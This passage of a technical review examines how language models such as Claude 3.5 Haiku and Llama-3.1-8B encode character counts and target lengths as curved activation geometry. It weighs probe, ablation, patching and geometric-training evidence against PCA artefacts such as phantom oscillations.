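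Using a single line width is another limitation. Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B makes larger errors on wider lines, so a model that fails at 150 characters might still work at 80. Llama also needs more examples than Haiku, which places newlines well by the third line. After only one to three earlier lines, Llama's breaks were off by 33 characters on average.

### Later layers and fewer dimensions

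T-Tech trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven models. At each model's best layer, they also averaged the activations for each count and ran PCA on the averages. Each model's layer count is added here for comparison.

| Model | Best layer | Layers in model | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 32 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 36 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
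| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 42 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 34 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 12 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 24 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 12 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In Haiku, the probe reached 0.985 after layer 1. The open models all peak later, though five of the seven peak in roughly the first quarter of the network. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's number of layers, so relative depth can't be compared.

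The probe scores predict behaviour poorly. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest score, although every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested gets at least 64 per cent of the newlines right. Linear probes can score low when the count lies on a strongly bent curve, which may explain part of this mismatch. The best layer for a linear probe is therefore the one where the count is closest to a straight line, which need not be the layer where the model computes or uses the count.

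The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B have some independent support. Todd and colleagues also found that the best probe was at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and that three components held 96.8 per cent of the variance. Ablating those three components made the model's line-breaking errors much larger, while ablating a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

Haiku's curve needs six components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, but most of the open models need only three. Gemma-2-9B needs a fourth, which raises its share from 93.9 to 97.6 per cent. Models with a less precise count may need fewer ripples to keep neighbouring counts apart, or averaging may hide the ripples. For counts spread evenly up to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with 5 in Haiku. If all of that error were scatter between tokens, averaging would shrink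 a wave with one cycle per line by 30 per cent and a wave with three cycles by 96 per cent. The open models' curves could then be more rippled than the averages suggest.

### One turn per line

In the plane of the first two components, the averages wind around the centre. T-Tech fitted a straight line to the angles of the points and estimated that a full turn takes 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B, 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 in GPT-2. Their table gives the unit as tokens, but they numbered the points by characters since the last newline, so the periods are in characters. The first three are close to the line width of 150, though the match may come from the range of counts T-Tech plotted rather than from the models.

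Llama's curve turns by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or only about 290 degrees over the whole line. The fitted period implies 2.33 degrees per character, so the curve must turn more slowly near its ends than in the middle. T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. This difference has no meaning, because PCA leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary and flipping one axis reverses the direction.

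### Features with misleading labels

Like Haiku, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 have sparse features for stretches of the line. T-Tech ranked features from published sparse autoencoders for these models by how much their average activation varied with the character count. For many of the top features, average activation rises to a peak and then falls. One Llama feature peaks at about 62 characters and one Gemma feature at about 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. Projecting the averages onto the space spanned by the selected features reproduces the curve closely in Llama and Gemma but less well in GPT-2.

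Many public feature collections include descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing text on which each feature is active. T-Tech found that the descriptions of counting features often sound plausible but miss the connection with the character count. A few text snippets with the active tokens highlighted don't reveal that all those tokens are about 62 characters from a newline. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with Haiku's features until they tested them on wrapped text. Searching these collections by description would therefore probably miss the counting features.

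### Counting down to the end of a sentence

T-Tech's replication covers the curve but not the heads that compare two curves. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found such heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while studying a different task. They gave the model prompts such as 'Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope"'. When asked for up to ten words, the model nearly always writes a sentence of exactly the right length. At 24 words, its median error is still less than four words.

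To find where the model stores the goal length, the researchers patched activations between prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. Suppose one prompt asks for 8 words and another for 12, and the model's answers begin with the same seven words. The researchers would stop the 12-word answer after the seventh word and replace the activation of one prompt token at one layer with the corresponding activation from the 8-word prompt. If "telescope", the last word of the 8-word answer, becomes a likely next word, that activation carries the goal length.

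The swap works on the token "-word", which comes right after the number, from about layer 4 to layer 18, and has almost no effect after that. The goal length has therefore reached this token by about layer 4, and later tokens last read it there at about layer 18.

In layer 18, only three heads write a sizeable output when they attend to "-word". L18H28 is strongest early in the sentence, L18H24 in the middle and L18H30 near the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and peaks just before the goal length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. Haiku also has three boundary heads in one layer, and their ranges overlap.

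The evidence for a countdown is weaker here than it looks. The researchers plotted the outputs against the fraction of the sentence completed, and a head that tracked this fraction, rather than the number of words left, would produce the same plot. They also chose the three heads by output size, not by ablation, so the causal evidence concerns the token and the layer but not the individual heads.

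### Lengths that the text only implies

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied goal lengths that the model has to infer, as it does line width. They used base64, a text encoding of binary data that looks like random letters and digits. Each prompt contained two random base64 strings of equal length between backticks, followed by a third.

They expected the model to store the length of a string on the backtick that closes it. To test this, they took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the two closing backticks with activations from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings. Haiku likewise stores line width on the newline that ends a line.

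Next, they compared how the model stores stated and implied lengths. Llama-3.1-70B lets groups of eight heads share the same keys, and all three countdown heads belong to one group, so one set of keys carries the goal length for all of them. The researchers collected these keys from three kinds of prompt:

- sentence prompts that state the number of words;
- prompts with repeated base64 strings;
- prompts with repeated DNA sequences.

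When each length in one kind of prompt is matched to the length in another kind whose key is most similar, the matched lengths lie close to a straight line, with an $r^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, so a fixed conversion rate links the units. The heads may compare lengths on a common scale, such as tokens, but this result doesn't establish which scale.

### Two curves inside the countdown heads

The geometric analysis also used base64 strings of 5 to 49 characters. Keys taken at the closing backtick of the second string encode the goal length, and queries taken at every position in the third string encode the current position. Projected onto three principal components, the keys and queries lie on two similar curves, with the key for each goal length close to the query for the matching position.

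Cosine similarities between the centred keys and queries show how each head compares the two numbers. In L18H24 and L18H30, similarity is highest where the current position roughly equals the goal length. In L18H28, it is highest where the goal length is somewhat greater than the current position, which fits this head's strong output early in the sentence. All three tables show ringing.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in Haiku's boundary heads, but they also showed that Haiku's two curves lie mostly in different dimensions before the QK matrix acts. Dunefsky and colleagues compare the curves only inside the heads, so they show that the curves line up there, but not whether the QK matrix had to rotate them into place.

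### Finding other countdowns without labels

The researchers used the sentence task to search ordinary text for other uses of the countdown. They averaged the output of layer 18's attention at a given distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, subtracted the average at all other distances, and used the resulting direction as a probe. They ran such probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chatbot conversations, and kept the passages with a strong response. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled these passages, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones.

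| Text in which the probe responds | How the model can know the length |
|---|---|
| Sequence of coin tosses | The chatbot's answer states the number |
| Number rounded to many digits | The request mentions 15 digits |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences have the same length |
| Cells of a plain-text table | The cells in the row above have the same width |
| SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint | The label "sha256" implies 64 characters |
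| Tweet quoted in a news article | Most tweets have at most 280 characters |
| Haiku | The form has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |

The tweets are an especially hard case because the articles don't mark where a tweet begins, so the model first has to detect that one has started. The DNA passages gave the researchers the idea for the repeated-string experiment, so the search led to at least one causal test.

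For most of these texts, the only evidence of a countdown is the probe's response. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how many strong responses had nothing to do with a countdown. The probe also reads the whole attention output of layer 18, which includes heads other than the three countdown heads. A direct test would be to ablate the three heads on the tweets and hashes and check whether the model still ends them in the right place.

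### Rows and columns in tables

Claude 3.5 Haiku also tracks row and column numbers in tables written in Markdown, a plain-text format in which vertical bars separate the cells. On 20 artificial tables, Gurnee and colleagues found sparse features that each respond to the bars of one particular row or column. The column number helps the model predict whether the next cell should contain text or a number.

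They then trained probes for the row and column numbers on larger tables. The similarities between the probes' weight vectors show ringing, and each set of vectors forms the baseball-seam curve when projected onto three principal components. A column number, like a character count, starts again on every line, but it counts bars rather than characters. It also differs from the cell width in the countdown search, which measures how much text a cell holds.

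The researchers observed these two curves but didn't test what the model does with them. Predicting a cell's contents requires knowing the column, but not how many columns remain. The model could therefore use the same curve for a lookup, without comparing two curves at an offset.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Curve | Offset comparison inside a head | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
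| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, six dimensions | Yes | Ablation and patching |
| Character count in open models | Yes, mostly three dimensions | Not examined | Ablation in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Goal length in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, with ringing | Yes | Patching of the stored length |
| Table rows and columns in Haiku | Yes, with ringing | Not examined | None |
| Remaining answer length in 7–8B models | Not examined | Not examined | Steering |

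Only two of the cases share a mechanism as well as a shape. In both, the model stores a length on the token that ends a span or, when the prompt states the length, on the token right after the number. Later tokens carry a running count, and a few heads in one layer compare the curve for the count with the curve for the stored length. This mechanism is unlikely to be a quirk of Haiku, since it appears in models from different companies on different tasks. The two studies aren't fully independent, though, because Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both and knew what to look for the second time.

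The last row of the table only superficially resembles a countdown. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of a model's own answer remain. Before the answer begins, a probe at the end of the prompt predicts its total length better than a constant guess does. On ordinary questions, the probe's error is 57 to 88 per cent of the constant guess's error. The researchers also pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the probe's direction at layer 24 on a set of maths problems. The average answer length then ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the push. They didn't test a random direction for comparison, and they leave open whether the model uses this estimate.

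Because the probe is linear, its accuracy doesn't reveal the shape of the representation. The bigger difference is that these answers have no fixed target length to compare with the current position. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rises by an average of 73 tokens when the model writes "Wait" and starts to reconsider, but falls by about one at comparable tokens. This jump fits a forecast of the remaining length better than a countdown to a fixed length, which would keep falling. However, the experiment didn't rule out that the probe had simply learned to associate "Wait" with long answers.

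## Testing whether models use a line, a curve or both

A linear probe can't distinguish a line from a curve. A PCA plot of the averages for each value isn't conclusive either, because PCA turns almost any smooth path into waves, so a helix in the plot may be an artifact of PCA.

### Waves from a random walk

The clearest demonstration uses data with no structure to find. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a path in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. If the walk has $n$ steps and the space has many more than $n$ dimensions, they prove that component $k$ traces a cosine and holds a fixed share $\rho_k$ of the variance:

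$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The waves appear because nearby points on the walk share most of their steps, so the typical distance between two points depends only on the number of steps between them. This kind of symmetry also produces the waves in the packing argument for ripples.

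| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% |
| First three together | – | 83% |
| First six together | – | 91% |

The first principal component rises or falls steadily along the random walk. A linear probe on it would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.986, as on the half circle, which is close to the score for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. A plot of the first two components forms an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. The third component bends the arch out of its plane, so it can look like one turn of a helix. A random walk therefore seems to have both a magnitude direction and a curve, although nothing uses either.

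The measured curves are more compact than this. Six components hold 95 per cent of the variance for Haiku's character count, and in most of the open models three components hold at least 94 per cent. But their compactness doesn't rule out the artefact, because smoother paths concentrate more variance in the first components. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added momentum to a random walk of limited length, more of its variance moved into the first components.

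The problem is well known in neuroscience, where Shinn named the waves "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that signals that are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, have wave-like principal components even if nothing in the brain oscillates. They also show that very different sets of points can have the same principal components, using three examples: a single cloud, a mixture of clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* applies the warning about random walks to plots of how a transformer's activations change from layer to layer.

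If the average activations for neighbouring counts lie close together, the model represents the count as a smooth path, and the smoothness is not an artifact of PCA. But a PCA plot can't establish that this path is a helix with a rotation that attention heads can use.

### Periods that follow the range

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies small networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, describes the signature of phantom oscillations as one frequency per principal component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. The paper argues that its own embeddings of proton numbers don't fit this pattern, because the first two components separate even numbers from odd ones. A smooth path can't produce that split, since it would have to jump back and forth at every step.

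Some of the position tables also pass this test. ALBERT's components come in pairs with the same frequency, and one of its strongest waves completes 49 turns over 512 positions. The helices in the Stanford versions of GPT-2 have several loops, which also makes them harder to dismiss than a curve with a single turn.

The evidence for a curve is more doubtful for character counts in open models. T-Tech and Todd and colleagues both fitted a period of about 155 characters to Llama-3.1-8B, using averages for counts up to 150. An artefact would also make about one turn over the sampled range. Applying the same procedure to a random walk of 150 steps gives a fitted period of about 184 from the first two components. This differs from 155, but the fitted period varies with the smoothness of the path, and T-Tech's fit for GPT-2, the model worst at breaking lines in their test, was 177.

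The order of the components supports the opposite conclusion. In Llama, the two components with the most variance rotate with the count and the third increases almost steadily, whereas in a random walk the steady component comes first and accounts for 61 per cent of the variance.

A better test is to extend the range of character counts. If lines ran to 300 characters, a real period of 155 would stay at 155 and the curve would start a second turn. Todd and colleagues measured how well an ideal helix with this period fits the activations of individual tokens. In the three dimensions they examined, the helix explains 69 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts from 20 to 300, because the curve doesn't start a second turn. This result fits a single open arc better than a helix with a fixed period. It isn't conclusive, because they found the three dimensions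 using lines of 150 characters, so longer counts may vary along other directions. Refitting both the directions and the period on the longer range would settle the question.

*Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) reports that activations in speech models make nearly one full turn per word, with an angle proportional to the share of the word that has passed. The smoothness artefact would also produce one turn per sampled range. But if short and long words trace the same circle in the same plane, smoothness alone doesn't explain why both complete the turn at the end of the word. The paper notes that its measure can't distinguish circles from some spirals.

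### Periods that don't follow the range

Todd and colleagues also studied how Llama answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which earlier work had found it does by ordinary addition. They trained probes on plain sums of numbers up to 199 to read the sine and cosine of a number at every period from 2 to 100. The best-fitting probes had periods linked to base ten, such as 2, 5 and 10, which match neither the range of the numbers nor the twelve-month cycle. The method also uses no PCA and compares each period with all the others, so smoothness can't explain the result.

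The theory of Karkada and colleagues answers the doubt differently. If the symmetry of word statistics shapes the curves for months and years, the waves are in the embeddings themselves, whatever method researchers use to plot them. The theory doesn't show that models use the whole curve, since a model could inherit a rippled curve from the text and read only its steadiest component. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to a sphere for stars and other celestial objects, and the same caveat applies there.

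Tests of how the model uses the curve give stronger evidence than any plot. The best example is the offset comparison in Haiku's boundary heads, which Gurnee and colleagues found in the heads' weights.

### Training only the geometry

Todd and colleagues tested whether making Llama's curve cleaner would make the model better at breaking lines. They froze the model's weights and trained adapters, which are small added matrices, in its first six layers. The training text was 1,600 web documents wrapped at random widths from 20 to 150 characters. They trained one version of the adapters to predict the next token, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the other with a training signal that depended only on the activations after those six layers.

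The target for count $v$ was the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\ \tfrac{v}{155}\right)$$

This target combines a circle with a magnitude direction. The researchers trained one linear probe for each of the three coordinates and rotated the ideal helix to match the model's averages. Training then moved the average for each count towards its target and halved the scatter of individual tokens around it, using an objective that did not reward correct newlines.

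The test used 300 documents wrapped at widths up to 300 characters. The error is the number of characters between the line width and the point where the model's first newline would break the line, counting the next word. Because the text is already wrapped correctly, the model can only be wrong by breaking too early.

The original model's average error was 13.5 characters. Training the geometry reduced it to 7.3, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. Most of the gap between the two methods came from prompts with few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, their errors differed by about 0.4 characters.

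### How much of the gain comes from the helix?

The result alone doesn't show that the helix matters, because any training signal that depends on the count might improve counting in the early layers. Todd and colleagues therefore tried other targets, and did the same for the month questions, where the ideal shape is a set of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

| Training target | Months: accuracy | Line breaks: error in characters |
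|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| The number itself, through a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| Circles only | 73.3% | 8.2 |
| Helix (circle and line) | – | 7.3 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Ideal shape in a random subspace | 28.4% | 10.6 |

For the months, circles beat the line by about 13 points. This margin is less certain than it looks, because the table gives results for each method's best settings. When the researchers chose the settings on a separate range of sums, circles and ordinary fine-tuning both averaged 62.8 per cent.

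For line breaking, the helix improves on the plain number by only 0.6 characters. A helix in a random subspace, where there is no reason to expect the model to store its count, achieves almost half of the full improvement, so much of the gain seems to come from having a better count, whatever its form.

The length of the range may also explain the small margin between the line and the helix. Over a single turn, the sine and linear coordinates have a correlation of about −0.78, so they are largely redundant. Circles and lines become separate codes only when the circle turns several times over the range, as the base-ten circles do.

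### Evidence for and against the helix in Llama

The strongest evidence for the curve comes from ablating the top three principal components, which raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The model clearly depends on these dimensions, but the ablation removes the straight axis and the rotating ones together, so it can't show which of them later layers use.

A second ablation removed the three directions that the helix probes read. This made little difference on lines of up to 150 characters, where the helix fits, but raised the error on longer lines, where it doesn't. The effect on shorter lines was probably small because a probe needs only some of the directions that carry the count, so the model could still use the rest. The idealised helix may therefore be a good way to read the count without being the code that the model depends on.

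Patching also provides evidence that the helix is not the full explanation. Todd and colleagues ran the original model but replaced its activations in the three helix dimensions with those of a trained model. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, whichever trained model supplied the activations. Replacing the whole vector after layer 5 recovered the full improvement. Replacing only the 16 directions that differed most between the two models made the error worse, and replacing even 1,024 of the 4,096 directions recovered only 68 per cent of the improvement. The improvement is therefore spread far beyond the curve that the training targeted. It becomes more compact later in the network, and between layers 14 and 20, replacing 64 directions recovered the same 68 per cent.

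Nor does the model's skill track the neatness of its curve:

| Model | Helix fit, counts 20–150 | Helix fit, counts 20–300 | Line-break error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| Geometry only | 0.93 | 0.34 | 7.3 |

The model that breaks lines best has a curve hardly cleaner than the original's. Using an ideal helix as the target in the subspace of the top three principal components didn't help either, with an error of 13.2, although removing that subspace does the most damage. Using the model's own averages as the target in the same subspace gave a lower error of 9.6, so the exact shape probably isn't the ideal helix.

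As a side effect, geometric training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent, and on the GSM8K maths problems from 52.5 to 49.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning left both almost unchanged.

Todd and colleagues regard the success of geometric training as functional validation of the earlier accounts of these curves. That is convincing for the months, where the ideal circles work better than a line and a random subspace doesn't work. For line breaking, the evidence supports the weaker claim that Llama depends on a curved, low-dimensional representation of the character count, which a helix describes approximately over the range where researchers fitted it.

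None of this refutes the account of Haiku, which counts more precisely. The best way to find out whether Llama-3.1-8B also slides one curve along another would be to search it for boundary heads.

### Monotone directions for dates and places

The evidence for lines comes mostly from facts stored in a model, not from counts it computes. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes. For each property, they asked several models about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They looked for the directions along which the activations vary most closely with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

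In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions predict the model's answer for birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Every property reached at least 0.79 except elevation, which reached 0.43. Shuffled answers gave no useful directions. Across the models, two or three dimensions hold about 80 per cent of the information that the method can recover, and two to six hold 95 per cent.

The researchers then added a multiple of a single direction to the activations and asked the question again. Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902 when its activations are unchanged. Pushing them one way or the other along a direction moved the answer as late as 2012 or as early as 1880. The correlation between the size of the push and the order of the answers was 0.98. Similar pushes changed the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to as low as 12,000 or as high as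 7.5 billion.

These interventions are evidence that a single direction can control a numeric answer, but for three reasons they are weaker evidence that the model stores the number as a magnitude.

- A push along a straight direction would also work on a curve with two distant ends. On a half circle, moving along the horizontal axis changes the nearest value steadily, just as a linear probe reads it steadily.
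- Five of the six directions that Heinzerling and Inui tried on Popper moved his birth year in the expected order with a correlation of at least 0.72. A single magnitude direction would make the others unnecessary.
- The answers don't move in proportion to the push. Zittau's population jumps from 40,000 to 1.3 billion in a few steps, and along one direction Popper's birth year falls to 1619 and then returns to 1888 as the push grows.

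Heinzerling and Inui's definition of "direction" also allows for a curve, since it covers low-dimensional subspaces as well as single lines. Longitude is the only property in their study that gives a reason to expect a curve, because 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west are the same meridian. They include it because it increases steadily almost everywhere else.

Birth years can lie on a curve, as years do in GPT-2, and still have a monotone direction, because the slowest wave over a range that doesn't wrap around is nearly straight. A model that only has to state a year could use this wave and ignore the faster ones. The line is then one coordinate of the curve, and a search for monotone directions will find it whether or not there are other coordinates.

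Comparing two numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a newer and better example of a task where a single direction suffices, because the interventions by Hindupur and colleagues changed the model's answer as the geometry predicted. Haiku's final decision to break a line also needs little more than two nearly straight scales, though this part of the account is not supported by an intervention.

### When each code is likely

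The cases suggest some conditions that favour a line or a curve. The table is inferred from a few studies that differ in model, task and method.

| Condition | Favours a line | Favours a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Range divided by the typical error | Small, as with next-word lengths of 1 to 15 characters | Large, as with Haiku's character count |
| Question that the model has to answer | Which number is larger? | Is the number at, or a fixed distance from, a target? |
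| Where the two numbers meet | At one token, where an MLP can compare them | At different tokens, through an attention score |
| Structure of the quantity | No repetition | A fixed cycle, such as the last digit in addition |

The type of comparison is probably the most important of these, because it has the best evidence on both sides. Qwen's choice of the larger number is evidence for a line, and Haiku's boundary heads are evidence for a curve. The evidence that precision matters is weaker. Judging by T-Tech's probe, Llama's count is typically off by about 20 characters, so it can distinguish only a few steps in a 150-character line of text, and the helix helps little as a training target in Llama. But a poor count, whatever its format, could explain both the low precision and the small benefit.

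Training small models on two versions of a line-breaking task could show whether the type of comparison or the need for precision determines if a model uses a line or a curve. Both versions would use the same text, wrapped at different maximum widths. In the easier version, the model would only signal whether a line of text had passed a fixed length, for which a straight-line representation is enough. In the harder version, it would break lines at widths that vary from text to text. If the type of comparison determines the representation, a curve that attention heads can shift should appear only in the harder version, even when both models count equally well. If precision matters more, the curve should appear in both versions once the lines of text are long enough, and it should fill more dimensions as they get longer.
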